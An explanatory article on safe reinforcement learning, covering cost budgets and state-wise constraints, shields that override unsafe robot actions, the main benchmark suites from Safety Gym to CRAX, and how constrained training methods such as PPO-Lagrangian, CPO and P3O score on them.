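# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks and shields that override a policy before it violates a constraint

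## Policies, constraints and overrides

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some errors are unacceptable, such as a robot injuring a person. There are two main approaches. In constrained training, the agent learns to respect a limit by itself. The other approach adds a separate component that checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. Computer scientists call this component a shield, and control engineers usually call it a safety filter.

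### A robot crossing a room

A wheeled robot might have to reach a marked goal on the far side of a room while avoiding pillars and off-limits patches of floor. Many times a second, the robot reads its state, here its position, its speed and its distance from the things around it, and takes an action, which is a command to the wheels. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which might be a small positive number for moving closer to the goal and a larger one for arriving. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. It is usually a neural network, and it often gives probabilities over actions instead of a single choice. An episode is one run of fixed length, and training changes the network to raise the expected total reward per episode.

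This reward has no term for the forbidden patches, and the shortest path may cross them. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) plots the behavior of two policies in a simulated version of the room. One, trained on reward alone, cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in one episode. The other, trained with a limit on hazard contact, drove around most of them and still reached 31.

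### A budget for the whole episode

To express such a limit, researchers give the environment a second output, the cost, which is separate from the reward. In the simplest version the cost is 1 at every step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It asks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ]  subject to  E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

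where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and d is the cost budget. A designer chooses d.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed this model as the standard for the field and introduced Safety Gym, a set of robot tasks based on it. The experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps, one unit of cost per unsafe step, and a budget of 25. Under those settings, a policy can be inside a hazard for up to 25 of every 1,000 steps, or 2.5% of the time, and still count as safe.

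The average also does not show how unsafe steps are distributed across episodes. A robot that avoids the hazard in nineteen episodes and sits in it for 500 steps of the twentieth has an average cost of 25, so it also meets the cost limit. An average limit may be acceptable when the hazard is a patch of floor that wears the wheels a little, but it is a poor definition of safety when the hazard is a person.

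The budget is popular largely because it is convenient. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and point out that expected total cost has the same mathematical form as expected total reward. The same algorithm can therefore estimate both.

### A limit at every step

A state-wise constraint drops the total and sets a limit w on each step separately:

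cₜ ≤ w  for every step t

With w = 0 and the same cost signal, the robot must never enter a hazard. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many critical requirements have this form. Their example is a robot that holds a glass and may release it only when the glass is on a stable surface. One early release ruins the task, even if the robot behaves well on the other 999 steps.

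A robot that never enters a hazard has a total cost of zero and therefore meets any budget. But a policy can satisfy a CMDP's constraint and still break the limit at particular steps, as *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) notes.

The chance constraint lies between the two and caps the probability that the robot enters a hazard at any point in the episode. A budget on the expected number of unsafe steps can stand in for it because, as Wachi and colleagues state, the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than that expected number. A budget of 25 doesn't limit the probability, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee a probability of at most 1% this way, the designer has to set the budget at 0.01. That would rule out a robot that meets the 1% limit by entering a hazard in only one episode out of a hundred but stays there for fifty steps, since its expected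 total is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that a suitable cost function can imply the probabilistic constraint, but that the two problems are not equivalent.

### Why not simply penalise the hazard?

Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the robot maximises r − w·c for some fixed weight w. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check beforehand how safe a given weight will make the robot. The robot drives through the hazards if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

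Tomilin and colleagues trained policies with a fixed penalty weight of 1.0 and a cost budget of 25 at three difficulty levels of the room task. At the easiest level, the average cost was 10.2, well under the budget, and the reward was 27.1. A method that adjusts its penalty during training used almost the whole budget there and reached a reward of 34.3. At the two harder levels, the fixed weight exceeded the budget, with costs of 50.2 and 87.5.

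More tuning might find a good weight for each room, but every attempt requires a full training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a systematic search elsewhere in deep learning that needed seven runs to hit one target. They also show that a suitable weight may not exist. Suppose the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + w·sin x. For any w below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any w above 1, it jumps to x = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the largest possible value of cos x. At w = 1 the two ends tie. No weight gives π/6, because the penalised curve bulges upwards between the ends and is always lowest at an end. The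 same problem can occur when training a neural network, and predicting whether it will requires knowing the trade-off curve near the limit, which is roughly what the training was meant to find.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that budgets improve accountability, which seems at least as important in practice. Raising a budget from 25 to 40 visibly changes the safety requirement, so somebody can contest it, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning.

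Their criticism does not extend to penalties that apply only to the excess above the limit. *CSPO* (2026) covers those penalties. Smooth penalties of this type generally match the constrained problem exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, but some non-smooth ones match it at a finite weight under extra conditions. Large weights make the training signal noisier and can make the policy overcautious.

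The usual remedy is to let the weight move. A Lagrangian method, the most common form of constrained training, raises the weight while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d))

Here λ is the weight and η controls how fast it changes. The designer sets the budget, and the algorithm searches for the weight. Even so, Ramirez and colleagues concede that a limit met in training may be violated on new data.

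### Safe afterwards, or safe all along

A policy that stays within its constraint budget at the end of training may have exceeded it earlier. An agent that learns by trial and error discovers that a hazard is harmful by driving into it. This harms nobody in a simulator, but with a physical robot the damage is real, even if the final policy is good.

Zhao and colleagues therefore separate methods that are safe after learning has converged from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe as well. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained training methods on a task in which a simulated humanoid must walk below a speed limit. All four finished within budget, but three had exceeded it during training, one by more than the full budget on average.

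Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Their budget corresponds to a rate of 0.025. Their simpler robots trained for ten million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at that rate would contain 250,000 unsafe steps and still satisfy the constraint on average throughout training. A shield can keep the rate lower from the first step if someone already knows enough about the robot and the room to build one.

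### The point of no return

Suppose the robot is heading for a wide pillar at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 2 metres. If the pillar is 1.5 metres away and the robot has no room to steer around it, a collision is already certain. Even if the robot brakes fully, it hits the pillar one second later at 1 metre per second.

The collision is a failure state, a state that counts as a violation. The robot's state at 1.5 metres is not a failure state, but it lies outside the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions still avoids every failure state. For a robot driving straight at a pillar, the safe set contains every combination of speed and distance in which the distance exceeds v²/2a. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) makes the same distinction with a drone flying too fast towards an obstacle. A shield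 that intervened only in the last metre would be too late to prevent the collision. It has to act while the robot is still inside the safe set, by rejecting any action that would take the robot out of it.

If the robot starts in the safe set and every action keeps the next state in the safe set, it never reaches a failure state. This follows by induction, and the guarantees of most shields rest on some version of the argument. These guarantees vary in strength. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within stated bounds, such as any wind up to a certain speed. A probabilistic guarantee is weaker and allows failure with some small probability. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may occasionally bump into things, but worry about using one for cars, where rare events can cause the worst accidents.

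Computing the whole safe set is often infeasible, so designers use a smaller region from which they can show that the robot can stay safe. Some such region is easy to find. For example, a robot standing still in an empty spot is safe as long as it stays there and nothing else in the room moves. Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return such a robot because it doesn't do anything. They also describe early self-driving prototypes that took the motorway exit after failing to merge into moderate traffic. A shield's permissiveness is how much safe behaviour it leaves untouched, and a shield built on a small region is not very permissive. The ideal shield, which Hsu and colleagues call least-restrictive, overrides an action only if it would take the system out of the full safe set.

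### What a shield consists of

A shield has three parts. A predictor estimates how dangerous an action would be in the current state. A decision rule uses that estimate to determine whether and how to intervene. The third part is a replacement action, often supplied by a cautious fallback controller, that the machine carries out instead of the policy's action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) calls these parts the safety monitor, intervention mechanism and fallback policy. An override occurs each time the shield replaces the policy's action.

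For the robot, the predictor can be the stopping-distance formula, the decision rule can be a threshold on the distance that would be left after stopping, and the fallback controller can be the brakes. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses nearly this design, but below the threshold its shield mixes the policy's command with braking in a fixed ratio, whereas most shields switch entirely to the fallback controller.

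A predictor may reject a safe action, which delays the robot, or accept an unsafe one, which voids the safety guarantee. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call a shield "provably" safe only if it never accepts an unsafe action. Such a shield needs a model of the robot and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety and, if anything, overestimates the uncertainty.

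### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort shields by what they do to the action. Suppose the robot will be half a metre from the pillar after its next step. The highest speed from which it can still stop is then 1 metre per second, but without a shield the policy would choose 1.4.

With masking, the shield works out which actions are safe before the policy chooses among them. The policy therefore cannot choose 1.4, and the robot drives at whichever permitted speed the policy selects. This requires the complete set of safe actions at every step and a learning algorithm that can work with a restricted set of actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, calls this arrangement pre-shielding. A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment and corrects the agent's choice afterwards.

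Replacement is one such correction. When the policy outputs 1.4 and the predictor rejects it, the shield substitutes another action, which need not be similar to the original. The substitute can be drawn at random from the safe actions or come from a fallback controller, which here would brake. When there is too little time to compute the whole set of safe actions, only a fallback controller is workable.

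Projection also corrects the choice afterwards, but keeps as close to it as it can. The shield solves

minimise the distance between a′ and a  subject to  a′ being verified safe

where a is the policy's action and a′ the one the robot executes. In the example a′ is 1 metre per second. A shield of this kind for continuous actions is a safety layer. The method needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which speeds and steering angles have and which a list such as "press the button, open the door, wait" may not.

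The choice among the three also affects how well the policy learns, because in two of them the robot executes a different action from the one the policy chose. None of them works when there is no verified action left to offer, substitute or project onto, which can happen if a gust or a sensor fault pushes the system out of the region the shield was built to protect. The designer has to decide beforehand what the machine does in that case, such as brake, land, or take the least dangerous action available.

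## The benchmark tasks and what they measure

A safety benchmark is a set of simulated tasks that researchers share to compare their methods. Each task gives an agent a job to do in a small world and returns a reward and a separate cost. Most suites offer each task at several levels of difficulty and rearrange the world at random before every episode, which stops the agent from memorising one safe route. Ray and colleagues complained that, before such suites existed, papers on safe exploration used different environments and scored results differently, so it was hard to tell which methods were ahead.

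### A grid with water around it

AI Safety Gridworlds, an early benchmark that Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2017, is a set of small two-dimensional grids that illustrate different safety problems. Only one of them measures safe exploration. In it, the agent has to cross an island to reach a goal without entering the water. The agent receives a reward, but the researchers judge it by a performance score that the agent can't see and that also accounts for safety.

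A hidden score helps show what an agent does when its reward leaves something out. It is less useful for testing a shield, because anyone who builds a shield has to know which states are unsafe. The grid also makes shielding very easy. The agent moves one square at a time and has no momentum, so the shield only has to check whether the next square is water. Shielding a robot that needs two metres to stop is harder, and testing that requires simulated physics.

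### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark suite of the same name, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails about when it starts to learn. A barrier can protect people near the arm, but the suite is meant for systems that need more than such simple measures. In all its tasks, a robot has to move through clutter.

There are three robots. Point moves in a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must learn to walk before it can attempt any task. Each robot is tested on three tasks. In Goal it moves to a series of marked spots, in Button it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push it moves a box to the marked spots.

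Five kinds of object can incur a cost:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not enter.
- Vases are small, fragile blocks that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Buttons incur a cost when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are moving objects that the robot must avoid.

A shield only needs the robot's stopping distance to avoid a pillar, but gremlins move, so it also has to predict where they will be.

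The three robots and three tasks make nine combinations, each with three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so its nine environments only test whether an algorithm can learn the task. The benchmark itself is the 18 environments at Levels 1 and 2, with more unsafe objects at Level 2. For groups with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend six environments that together include every robot, task and level at least once.

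Besides the trouble with penalty weights, they argue that a separate cost can be reused across tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for teaching a robot to assemble another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building.

Safety Gym scales every control to run from −1 to 1. This matters especially for safety layers, because the scale determines which safe action counts as nearest to the policy's choice. For Point, a change of 0.2 in the turning control counts as the same size as a change of 0.2 in the driving control, even if one turns the robot sharply and the other barely moves it. Ray and colleagues warn that such methods can be sensitive to the choice of scale, and suggest that future designs could use a scale on which equal distances correspond to equal amounts of energy.

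### One episode of the Goal task

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, keeps the Goal task. According to its *Goal* documentation, a Level 1 episode has eight hazards, one vase and a goal, all at random positions in a square three metres across. To lay out an episode, the original Safety Gym code, *engine.py*, draws a position for each object, rejects positions too close to another object, and restarts the layout if an object still does not fit after 100 draws. It then computes the cost and stops with an error if the robot would start the episode in violation of a constraint.

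Point has no map of its surroundings. At each step, it receives 12 numbers from its own sensors, which measure acceleration, velocity, rate of turn and the magnetic field along three axes each. Another 48 numbers come from three simulated lidars, one for the goal, one for hazards and one for vases. A real lidar measures distances with a laser, but here the simulator calculates the readings from the objects' positions. Each lidar divides the robot's surroundings into 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees and gives the distance to the nearest object of its type in each sector, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with a range of three metres.

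The robot answers with two numbers, one for driving and one for turning, and the environment returns a reward:

rₜ = β·(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)

Here D is the distance to the goal and β is a constant. The robot also gets a bonus when it arrives. In the default settings of *engine.py*, β and the bonus are both 1 and the goal has a radius of 0.3 metres. If the robot starts 2 metres from the goal's centre, its distance rewards add up to 1.7 by the time it reaches the goal's edge, whichever route it takes, because it regains any reward lost by moving away when it returns. The bonus brings the total to 2.7.

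A detour around a hazard takes time but doesn't reduce the reward from the current goal. Reward and safety still conflict because each episode lasts 1,000 steps and a new goal appears as soon as the robot reaches the old one, so a robot that takes detours reaches fewer goals.

The cost is 1 for every step inside a hazard. OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses a hazard radius of 0.2 metres for these tasks. A robot that covers two centimetres per step needs 20 steps to drive across the middle of one, for a cost of 20. The usual limit of 25 per episode therefore allows one full crossing and five more steps inside a hazard. At this level, the robot can knock the vase aside without adding any cost.

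Entering a hazard does not slow the robot down or end the episode, and the robot can keep collecting reward while inside. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a square four metres across, and hitting a vase also incurs a cost. Ray and colleagues cap the cost of each step at 1, so a robot that pushes a vase while standing in a hazard incurs no more cost than a robot that does only one of these.

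### Three numbers for each training run

Ray and colleagues record the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. Average cost has to be read alongside average reward, because a robot that never moves has a cost of zero.

The ranking puts every policy that exceeds the cost budget below every policy that meets it, regardless of reward. When two policies trained for the same length of time both meet the budget, one ranks higher if it is better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. Neither ranks higher if one earns more reward and the other has a lower cost rate.

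To average over tasks with different scales, they divide each result by the result of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that here ignores cost entirely. For cost, they count only the excess over the budget:

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / (C_PPO − d)

C is the average cost per episode of the method under test, C_PPO is PPO's average cost, and d is the budget. If the budget is 25, PPO's cost is 125 and the method's cost is 35, the normalised violation is 10/100, or 0.1. If PPO meets the budget, a tiny positive number replaces the denominator. A method that ends below budget scores 0 rather than a negative number, so a low cost on one task cannot cancel out an overrun on another.

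The cost rate is the most relevant of the three for a shield meant to work from the first step of training, but it can still hide a bad start. A run with 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million steps and none in the next nine million has a cost rate of 0.01, below the 0.025 that corresponds to the budget. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for runs of very different lengths, and also that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

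### Speed limits, cameras and several agents

Safety Gym used the MuJoCo physics simulator through a software package that stopped receiving updates after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite to use MuJoCo directly and extended it.

In the velocity tasks, legged robots earn more reward by running faster, but each step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. For robots that move on a plane, speed is √(vₓ² + v_y²). There are no obstacles, so a shield only has to predict how an action will change the robot's speed. In the Circle task, the constraint depends on the robot's position. The robot earns reward for moving around a circle, but parts of the circle lie beyond a boundary that it must not cross. The best safe route therefore follows the boundary in a straight line wherever the circle extends past it.

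Other tasks replace the lidars with a camera, with or without depth information. The settings include a construction site and a racetrack with grass beside it. An agent with a camera has to learn which patches of colour are dangerous, which is unnecessary with a lidar that detects only hazards.

The suite also has tasks for several agents. Some split one body between agents, for example with one controlling the front legs of a four-legged robot and another the back legs. In Safety-Gymnasium's *multi goal* task, each robot looks for the goal of its own colour and must avoid both the hazards and the other robots. The other robots make it harder for a shield to predict whether an action is safe, because that can depend on what they do at the same moment. In another group of tasks, one robot hand throws a ball to another. One of these tasks has a forefinger joint that can move 20 degrees either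 way but must stay within 10.

Alongside the tasks, Ji and colleagues published SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, each in its own file, and compared their code line by line with existing versions where they could. On the Level 1 Goal task with Point, constrained policy optimisation, a well-known constrained training method, finished at 1.10 times the budget in SafePO but at 1.99 and 2.05 times the budget in two other libraries. A gap between two published methods can therefore come from the code rather than the idea, which is a good reason to have such a library. The 16 algorithms include constrained training methods and versions of ordinary reinforcement learning that ignore cost, but no shields.

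### Equations, game screens and production plans

Yuan and colleagues took a different approach in safe-control-gym (2022). Its machines are simple: a cart that balances a pole, and quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. What sets it apart is that it supplies their equations of motion in symbolic form, so a shield can calculate what an action will do before the machine carries it out. For a quadrotor that only moves up and down, the equation is

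vertical acceleration = T/m − g

where T is the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Given the current height and speed, a shield can use this to work out whether the drone can still stop before it hits the floor.

As Ji and colleagues note, users of safe-control-gym can also disturb the machine's inputs, its state and its inertial properties, such as its mass, which lets them test a robust guarantee. If a drone is 10% heavier than the shield assumes, the thrust meant to make it hover lets it accelerate downwards at about 0.9 metres per second squared. A shield whose guarantee covers that range of masses must still keep the drone off the floor. Ordinary navigation tasks don't usually include this test, because nobody has stated what range of errors the shield should withstand.

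Bullet-Safety-Gym (Gronauer, 2022) is closer to Safety Gym. It also has navigation tasks with a cost separate from the reward, but it runs on a different physics engine, Bullet.

HASARD (2025) replaces the robot with a character in a first-person shooter. It builds on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game *Doom*, and the agent chooses its actions based on what the screen shows. The screen shows only what is in front of the agent, so a shield that relied on the current image alone would miss any danger behind the agent.

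SafeOR-Gym (2025) takes its tasks from operations research rather than robotics, covering decisions such as how much stock to hold and when to run a machine. A violation is a plan that breaks a rule, for instance by filling a tank beyond its capacity. Tomilin and colleagues cite SafeOR-Gym as another suite whose experiments use the usual limit on expected total cost.

### CRAX and the price of a fair comparison

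Tomilin and colleagues designed CRAX because simulating robots on ordinary processors is slow. CRAX runs both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor, which can handle thousands of copies of a task at once. On three tasks found in both suites, run on the same hardware, Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second. CRAX peaked at about 340,000 on one task and about a million on the other two, making it 25 to 180 times as fast. With only a few parallel copies, Safety-Gymnasium was faster. The researchers estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

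This speed matters because training results depend heavily on chance. Researchers repeat a run with different random seeds, the starting points of the random number generator, and average the results. In the CRAX experiments, the margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two seeds. It fell to 40% with three seeds, the number Ray and colleagues had used, and to 22% with five. On two tasks, the margin was even narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree, so a small experiment can look more reliable than it is.

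CRAX has eight tasks with three levels each. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity come from Safety-Gymnasium, and the other four are new. A humanoid has to move forward under an imaginary low ceiling, and a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the ground. A walker has to step around marked zones, and a robot arm has to reach a target without passing over hazards. Agents can use sensor readings or images. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made some of the inherited tasks harder, so CRAX scores are generally not comparable with scores on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks of the same name.

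The cost has changed as well. For a round hazard that the robot can pass through, it is

c = k·max(0, 1 − x/R)

where x is the distance from the hazard's centre, R its radius and k a weight. The cost is greatest at the centre and falls to zero at the edge. This is arguably more realistic than a flat charge, but a budget of 25 no longer means 25 unsafe steps. If k is 1, a robot can spend 250 steps just inside the edge, at 90% of the radius, and still meet the budget.

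Not every task tests safety at every level. At Level 1, even a policy trained on reward alone stayed within the cost budget in the low-ceiling and marked-zone tasks, so a good safety score there doesn't distinguish a safe method from one that ignores cost.

### What the suites leave out

| Suite | Physics | What the agent observes | Cost | Model supplied for a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | None, squares on a grid | The grid | Part of a hidden score | No, but the grid is small enough to write one out |
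| Safety Gym | MuJoCo | Robot sensors and lidar, optional images | 1 per unsafe step | No |
| Safety-Gymnasium | MuJoCo, and Isaac Gym for the robot hands | Sensors and lidar, or images | Usually 1 per unsafe step | No |
| safe-control-gym | Simulated cart-pole and quadrotors | Position, speed and angle | Violations of limits on states and inputs | Yes, symbolic equations |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Bullet | Robot sensors | Separate cost signal | No |
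| HASARD | Game engine | First-person images | Separate cost signal | No |
| SafeOR-Gym | None, planning problems | Quantities in the plan | Separate cost signal | No |
| CRAX | MuJoCo on a graphics processor | Sensors and lidar, or images | Flat or graded, depending on the task | No |

Most published scores are total costs, although the environments allow other measures. Safety Gym returns a cost at every step and lets the researcher choose the constraint and the budget. Researchers could therefore use the same runs to report how many episodes had no violations, which is the measure needed to evaluate a shield meant to prevent every violation. The standard metrics also omit how many times a shield overrides the policy.

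The suites also represent harm as a numerical cost that has no further consequences. In Safety Gym's standard scoring, brushing against a vase for one step adds the same cost as pushing against a pillar at full power for one step. Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. Ji and colleagues add that their suite doesn't fully cover constraints that arise when people and machines work together, and that results may not carry over well to complex real applications. OpenAI hoped in 2019 that measures of this kind might one day help governments set safety standards, but meeting a limit on average cost in a simulated room would be weak evidence for that purpose.

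The lack of a model of the robot's motion is the biggest obstacle to testing shields. A shield for the Goal task needs information about how quickly the robot can brake and turn, which the 60 sensor readings don't include. OmniSafe fills part of the gap with a function that calculates the cost from an observation, so a method that predicts the next observation can also check whether it would be unsafe. To make that prediction, a researcher can derive the robot's equations of motion by hand or train a neural network to approximate them. The shield can also run a copy of the simulator ahead of time, but then its predictions are perfect, and its score is a poor guide to how it would perform on a physical robot.

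## How constrained training scores on the benchmarks

The suites give an agent a reward and a cost but no model of its own motion. Constrained training, the main alternative to a shield, needs only the reward and cost, so most published benchmark scores come from it. The methods below all change the policy in small steps and differ mainly in how the cost affects each step.

### A penalty weight that overshoots

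After each batch of episodes, the Lagrangian method updates its penalty weight with the rule introduced earlier, λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d)). An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to increase reward − λ·cost. The combination is called PPO-Lagrangian if that algorithm is PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian if it is trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

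The weight λ lags behind the cost, so the cost swings around the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.025, and the policy starts with a cost of 45. Each round of training changes the cost by 20·(1 − λ), so a weight of 1 holds it steady.

| Round | Weight, standard update | Cost | Weight, with proportional term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 45 | 1.00 | 45 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 35 | 2.00 | 25 |
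| 2 | 1.75 | 20 | 1.50 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 7.5 | 1.00 | 15 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 3.8 | 0.75 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 10.6 | 0.75 | 25 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 24.7 | 0.88 | 27.5 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 38.9 | 1.00 | 27.5 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 46.2 | 1.06 | 26.3 |

With the standard update, the cost is under budget after round 2, but the weight has climbed to 1.75 and takes three more rounds to fall below 1. Meanwhile the cost drops to 3.8, so the policy gives up reward to be safer than the budget requires. The weight then falls too far, and by round 8 the cost is higher than it was at the start.

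Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the problem to the fact that the weight is a running sum of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. Their PID-Lagrangian method adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_I·(sum of past excesses) + K_P·(current excess) + K_D·(latest change in cost))

The excess is the average cost minus the budget, and the three K values are constants that the designer chooses. The proportional term, K_P, makes the weight respond at once to the current cost. The right-hand columns of the table show the same example with this term added at K_P = 0.025, and the swings shrink. The derivative term, K_D, responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the budget, though Stooke and colleagues warn that this term can cause instability.

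Other groups have had mixed results with PID-Lagrangian. Tomilin and colleagues found that it exceeded the budget less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every easy-level CRAX task where either exceeded it. Ji and colleagues also saw fewer badly unsafe episodes. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. Part of the difficulty is setting the method's three constants. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a self-adjusting update because PID versions need retuning for each environment.

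### Putting the budget into the update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) has no weight that carries over from one round to the next. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead solve a small constrained problem at every update. Starting from the current policy π_k, CPO looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[A_r]  subject to  C(π_k) + E[A_c]/(1 − γ) ≤ d  and  KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

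A_r is an action's advantage, which is how much more reward it brings than the current policy's average in the same state, and A_c is the same quantity for cost. C(π_k) is the current policy's expected cost. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. The first constraint keeps the new policy's predicted cost within the budget. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, with KL measuring how much their action probabilities differ. This is necessary because the algorithm makes its predictions from states the old policy visited, and a very different policy would visit others.

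Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one exact update can exceed the budget:

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. The guarantee can be very loose. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows a cost of 140 above the budget, which rules out nothing because a cost of 1 at every step adds up to only 100 under this discount.

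In practice CPO also uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, which can be wrong. If the policy exceeds its cost limit and no single update would bring it within the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost.

### P3O and FOCOPS

P3O adds a penalty to PPO that applies only to the predicted excess over the budget:

maximise reward − κ·max(0, predicted cost − d)

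The weight κ grows while the policy is over budget. Below the budget the penalty is zero, so training doesn't reward the policy for keeping a margin. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the abrupt start of the penalty destabilises training near the limit. Their variant adds a small bonus for being under budget, which levels off so that it doesn't reward staying far below the limit.

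FOCOPS solves nearly the same problem as CPO in two stages. It first finds the best nearby set of action probabilities, whether or not the neural network can produce them, and then trains the network to match them as closely as possible. This avoids CPO's compute-intensive matrix calculations.

### The 2019 scores and later tests

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two Lagrangian methods on the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, and CPO did much worse on safety. Its average excess over the cost budget was 59% of that of unconstrained PPO, compared with 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian and 1.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian. But CPO kept 78% of PPO's reward, while PPO-Lagrangian kept only 24% and TRPO-Lagrangian 33%. With Doggo, the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward.

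This result contradicted the 2017 paper, although Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attributed it to CPO's approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 experiments had used to shape the cost. They tuned each method by hand, used three random seeds, and cautioned that none of the scores was the best its method could achieve.

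Later tests support part of the 2019 finding. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also ranks Lagrangian methods above CPO and its relatives on safety, and reports that the CPO family sacrifices safety to keep its reward high when robots have many joints. In the scores that Ji and colleagues published for 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met the budget on 14 and CPO on 8. But TRPO-Lagrangian, which is a closer comparison because CPO is built on TRPO, also met it on only 8, and PID-Lagrangian on 9. On the six speed-limit tasks, CPO met the budget every time and PPO-Lagrangian five times. The 2019 result therefore seems to depend on the task and the underlying algorithm.

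### Twenty-four tests in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026. They trained seven constrained methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels, for 500 million steps each, with ten seeds and a cost budget of 25. They averaged each final policy's reward and cost over 128 episodes. A method won a test if it had the highest reward among the methods within budget.

| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Tests within budget |
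|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Moving penalty weight | 2 | 96% |
| PID-Lagrangian | Moving weight with damping | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Growing penalty on the excess | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limited update, then fit the network | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates reward steps and cost steps | 3 | 58% |

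PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method but often sacrificed a lot of reward. On the hardest Goal task it earned a reward of 7.0 at a cost of 18.8, while P3O earned 56.0 at a cost of 23.5. Some of PPO-Lagrangian's successes in staying within the cost budget are also weak evidence of safe behaviour. In the hardest version of the six-legged walking task, it met the budget but earned zero reward. FOCOPS did well at navigation but barely learned to walk, which also kept its costs on the walking tasks low.

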